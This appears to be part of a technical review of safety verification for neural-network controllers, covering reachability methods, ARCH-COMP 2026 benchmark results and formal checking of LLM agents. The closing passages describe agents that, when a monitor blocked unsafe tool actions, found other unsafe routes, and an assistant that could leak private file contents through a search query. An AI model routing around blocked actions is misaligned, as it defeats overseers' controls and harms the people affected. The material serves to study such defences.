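| Problem | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, goal |
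|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Rotating aircraft | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

The forward method checks both requirements in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC's two runs together took less than half as long as the forward run on the car, but almost twice as long on the aircraft.

All these proofs cover a bounded horizon of 10, 20 or 50 steps. FABRIC doesn't test whether its backward sets have stopped growing. Even if it did, the boxes might keep growing after the true sets had stopped, because each box includes some states that can't reach the forbidden set.

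### Exact sets in both directions

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds the initial states that lead to a forbidden set without running the network backwards. The method calculates forwards and keeps each initial state paired with the state it leads to t steps later. Restricting the final states in these pairs to the forbidden set gives the initial states that lead there, while restricting the initial states gives the forward reachable set.

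They store the pairs as a hybrid zonotope, which has ordinary zonotope factors, factors that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect them. The two-valued factors let it represent several separate pieces, including both pieces of a ReLU's graph. The description is exact for ReLU networks, but every ReLU whose input can change sign adds one two-valued factor, four ordinary ones and three equations. To limit this growth, engineers can cap the number of two-valued factors. The method then keeps the exact description for the ReLUs where an approximation would add the most area, and encloses the graphs of the others in triangles.

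The main test used two connected carts. One recurrent network with 4 memory units modelled the carts and another with 8 imitated their controller. After five steps, the exact set needed nine two-valued factors. Zhang and Xu could use the backward set to identify initial states that lead to a chosen unsafe region at step five, and the runs that lead there. These results apply to the learned model of the carts, which may behave differently from the real carts.

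The safety result again covers only a fixed number of steps, even when the sets are exact. Checking that the backward sets have stopped growing wouldn't be enough to extend it to unlimited time, because the pairs contain the carts' positions and speeds but not the networks' memory. Every run starts with that memory at zero, but later in a run the same positions and speeds can occur with different memory and lead to different states. An invariant for this system would have to include the memory values.

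## What current tools can prove

Many methods for enclosing reachable sets have been implemented in software, and the ARCH-COMP competition tests them on a shared set of problems. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 problems, including VerticalCAS.

Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on the same 64-core server but didn't rank them. They point out that the choice of problems may favour some tools and that the tools are written in programming languages that differ in efficiency. The developers also tune their tools for each problem, for example by choosing how finely to split the initial set. The running times therefore show how fast a tool can be when an expert has tuned it, and they don't include the work of finding good settings.

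Together, the tools proved or disproved the requirements of ten problems, counting VerticalCAS with its fixed pilot rules. They did neither for spacecraft docking and CartPole. The table shows the most instructive results.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No verdict |
| Airplane | Disproved, 6.8 s | Disproved, 6.1 s | Disproved, 1.9 s |
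| Navigation, ordinary controller | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | No verdict | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Disproved, 5.6 s | Disproved, 1.2 s | Disproved, 0.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | No verdict | No entry | No verdict |
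| CartPole | Proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | No verdict | No entry |

The table leaves out immrax, whose assumption of continuous feedback makes it hard to compare with the others.

### Two aircraft with 12 state variables

The quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 units that updates its commands every 0.1 seconds. The aircraft's position and velocity along each axis can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and it must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds.

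CORA analysed the whole initial set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 parts and took about a hundred times as long. JuliaReach wasn't precise enough for the full set, although simulations suggested that the controller works. JuliaReach succeeded when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, which reduced the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

The airplane problem also has 12 state variables, yet three tools settled it in under seven seconds. Its requirement is false, so one run that violated it was enough to disprove it. JuliaReach started a run from the highest allowed value of every variable, and the aircraft drifted too far sideways within seven control periods.

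The number of units in the network doesn't explain the quadrotor's difficulty either. The small vehicle that has to reach a target within ten seconds has a controller with 500 hidden units, more than twice as many as the quadrotor's. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that the vehicle meets this requirement. But that vehicle has only four state variables, and its initial ranges are at most 0.05 wide, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor.

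### How the controller affects the proof

In the navigation problem, a robot must drive around a square obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The organisers supply two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained using whole sets of states.

CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. The set-trained controller was easier to verify with all three tools, which is good evidence that training can make a controller easier to verify without shrinking its network, although the comparison covers only one pair of controllers on one task.

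The results also show why ranking the tools would be misleading. CORA was slower than CROWN-Reach on the ordinary controller but about ten times as fast on the set-trained one. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach proved a requirement that CORA could not prove.

The double pendulum has two links, one on top of the other, and two motors that must keep it upright. All three tools quickly disproved the requirement for the controller called "more robust". For the "less robust" controller, CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 67 seconds with 225 parts, and JuliaReach proved it in nearly 14 minutes with 72 parts.

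The names suggest that the wrong controller failed, but the two controllers face different requirements:

| Controller | Allowed range for all four state variables | Duration | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less robust" | −1.7 to 2 | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| "More robust" | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 s | 0.02 s |

In both cases, every variable starts between 1 and 1.3. The "more robust" controller can therefore start as little as 0.2 below its upper limit, while the other starts at least 0.7 below its own. CROWN-Reach's counterexample starts with all four variables at 1.3. These verdicts don't show which controller is better, because neither controller was tested against the other's limits.

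### Spacecraft docking and CartPole

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must slow down as it gets closer. For 40 seconds, it has to satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Nobody in the competition has proved the requirement for the full set of initial states, even though the system has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, and simulated runs look safe.

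Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, the only nonlinear one of its kind in the competition. The starting conditions probably add to the difficulty. At the nearest starting position, the distance is about 99 and the speed limit is about 0.403. The spacecraft can start there at 0.396, less than 2% below the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure exceeds the limit.

JuliaReach did prove the requirement after the range of both starting velocities was halved. That lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 and increases the smallest initial margin from about 0.007 to 0.205. With the full set, CORA's enclosure grew out of control during the 40 seconds, a more basic problem that a simpler speed limit wouldn't have fixed.

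CartPole is another version of the pole-balancing task. Between seconds 8 and 10, the cart must be within 0.001 of the centre of its rail, and the pole must be almost perfectly upright and still. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a run contains 500 updates, ten times as many as in the quadrotor problem. Each update can enlarge the enclosure slightly, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail.

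CORA's results table marks CartPole as verified, but with an asterisk. The proof covers an initial set cut to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach returned no verdict on "Balancing", which appears to be the same problem.

GoTube, a statistical tool, may be able to handle the larger set, but it encloses the runs only up to a chosen level of confidence. Its developers say in the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) that it doesn't accumulate error from step to step and can therefore handle larger initial sets, with CartPole as an example. GoTube took part in the competition in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026.

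### Limits of size and pace of progress

The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest numbers of inputs and control outputs are 12 and six, both in the airplane problem. (This leaves aside the nine scores in VerticalCAS, which select a single advisory.)

These figures describe the problems the organisers chose, so they don't establish an upper limit. Open-loop verifiers can analyse larger networks, and CROWN-Reach's developers claim their method of bounding a network scales to very large ones. But the competition provides no evidence that a closed-loop proof would succeed at that size. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder problems with larger networks and more complex environments.

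The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems and the same hardware a year earlier. The four tools that returned in 2026 produced essentially the same verdicts in both years. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. In 2025, other tools settled every case that NNV settled.

The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's developers reorganised the libraries that compute its Taylor models, which cut the proof time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. On a problem with a cart, a spring and a rotating weight, the time fell from 232 to 66 seconds. Some other cases became slower, including navigation with the set-trained controller, which went from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds. Despite the faster software, the returning tools verified only one more case in 2025 than in 2024.

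### Agents driven by language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an LLM agent, other software turns this text into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. The results of those actions become part of the LLM's next input, so the agent runs in a loop like any other controller.

The agent has far more possible outputs than anything in ARCH-COMP. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, and a program that checked a trillion of them per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to finish. Researchers therefore look for a smaller model in which many different texts count as the same action.

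#### A model of tool calls

Suppose an office assistant has tools to read a private file, ask the user for approval and send an email. Once it has read the file, it must not send an email without approval. The state only has to record whether the assistant has read the file and whether the user has approved, which gives four possible states.

With three tools, ten calls can form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, but a checker has to examine only 12 combinations of state and call. If the surrounding software blocks the email tool whenever the assistant has read the file without approval, no sequence of calls, however long, leads to a forbidden email. The proof assumes the LLM can request any tool at any time, so it doesn't depend on what the LLM writes.

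The guarantee covers every LLM, but only within this finite model, so it depends on the list of tools. If engineers add a web search, the assistant could put text from the file into a search query. The private data would then leave without an email, by a route that the four-state model doesn't contain.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. In the model-checking studies, researchers translate an agent's plan into a finite-state machine and check it against a formal requirement. Other methods inspect a workflow's graph before the agent starts. Fifteen of the 38 studies use checks that run before execution, and most of these need a finite workflow specified in advance.

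Checking a plan is also a narrower task than reachability verification. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as one finite sequence of actions and check whether it satisfies the requirement. A positive result covers only that plan, and the agent may produce a different one next time.

Someone must also write the requirement in a formal language. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A checker can correctly prove that a controller meets a mistranslated requirement, and engineers may then believe they have a guarantee they lack.

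#### Checking one particular LLM

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested what specific LLMs actually do in a finite environment with known probabilities. Their tool works as follows:

1. It describes the current state in a written prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to the LLM and extracts an action from the reply. If the reply contains no valid action, the tool can substitute a default.
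3. It adds every state to which that action can lead.
4. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. A model checker called Storm then calculates the exact probability of reaching a forbidden state.

In symbols, the controller is

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

where I writes the prompt for state s, f is the LLM and O extracts the action. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply.

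The experiments used five small open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights. One test was a larger version of the frozen lake, with 16 tiles and four holes, where the agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The last row shows a conventional network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Controller | Probability of falling into a hole | Reachable states | Time |
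|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | Under 1 s |

Mistral's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the agent can never reach the goal. It has only four reachable states, and the shortest route visits seven tiles, counting the first and last. An agent that always answered "up" would produce exactly the four states and ten transitions in the results. It would slide back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes.

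In a second test, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel. Three of the five LLMs ran out with probability 1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 never did. But two of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained no valid action, so the actions substituted for them may partly explain its good result.

These models have billions of weights, whereas the ARCH-COMP networks have at most about a thousand neurons. The method can handle models this large because it doesn't analyse their weights. It needs one reply from the LLM for each reachable state, and in a finite environment those replies cover every reachable state. With a continuous position or speed, a finite list of replies would leave some states unchecked, just as a finite sample of runs does.

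The running time depends on the number of states and how long the LLM takes to answer. The largest model the tool completed, for a simulated stock market, had 691 states and took 678 seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the frozen lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market. Gross and colleagues ran the LLMs on a laptop-class processor, so faster hardware would shorten these times considerably.

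The guarantee covers the LLM together with its prompt wording, action parser and random seed, inside the modelled environment. Changing any of these creates a different controller, which needs a new check. The LLM must also choose each action from the current state alone. If the prompt includes the whole history, every path through the lake produces a different prompt, so the tool can no longer merge paths that reach the same state. With three possible moves at each step, ten steps could then require tens of thousands of replies instead of 17.

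#### Probabilities of text

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents an LLM's output as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. A model checker can then calculate the probability of reaching a specified kind of output.

The number of sequences remains an obstacle for any calculation of this kind. If engineers follow only the five most likely tokens at each of ten positions, they still have almost 9.8 million sequences to check. If those five tokens have a combined probability of 95% at each position, the checked sequences have a combined probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if all of them are safe, the calculation shows only that the probability of an unsafe output is at most about 40%.

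#### Blocking actions during a run

Engineers can also check each action just before the agent carries it out. This works for agents that plan as they go, and Dantas and colleagues consider it the most mature way to enforce safety. In one study of household agents, these checks reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, because a monitor can't check actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet.

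Blocking actions one at a time may leave the forbidden set reachable by another route. In a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. That result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.
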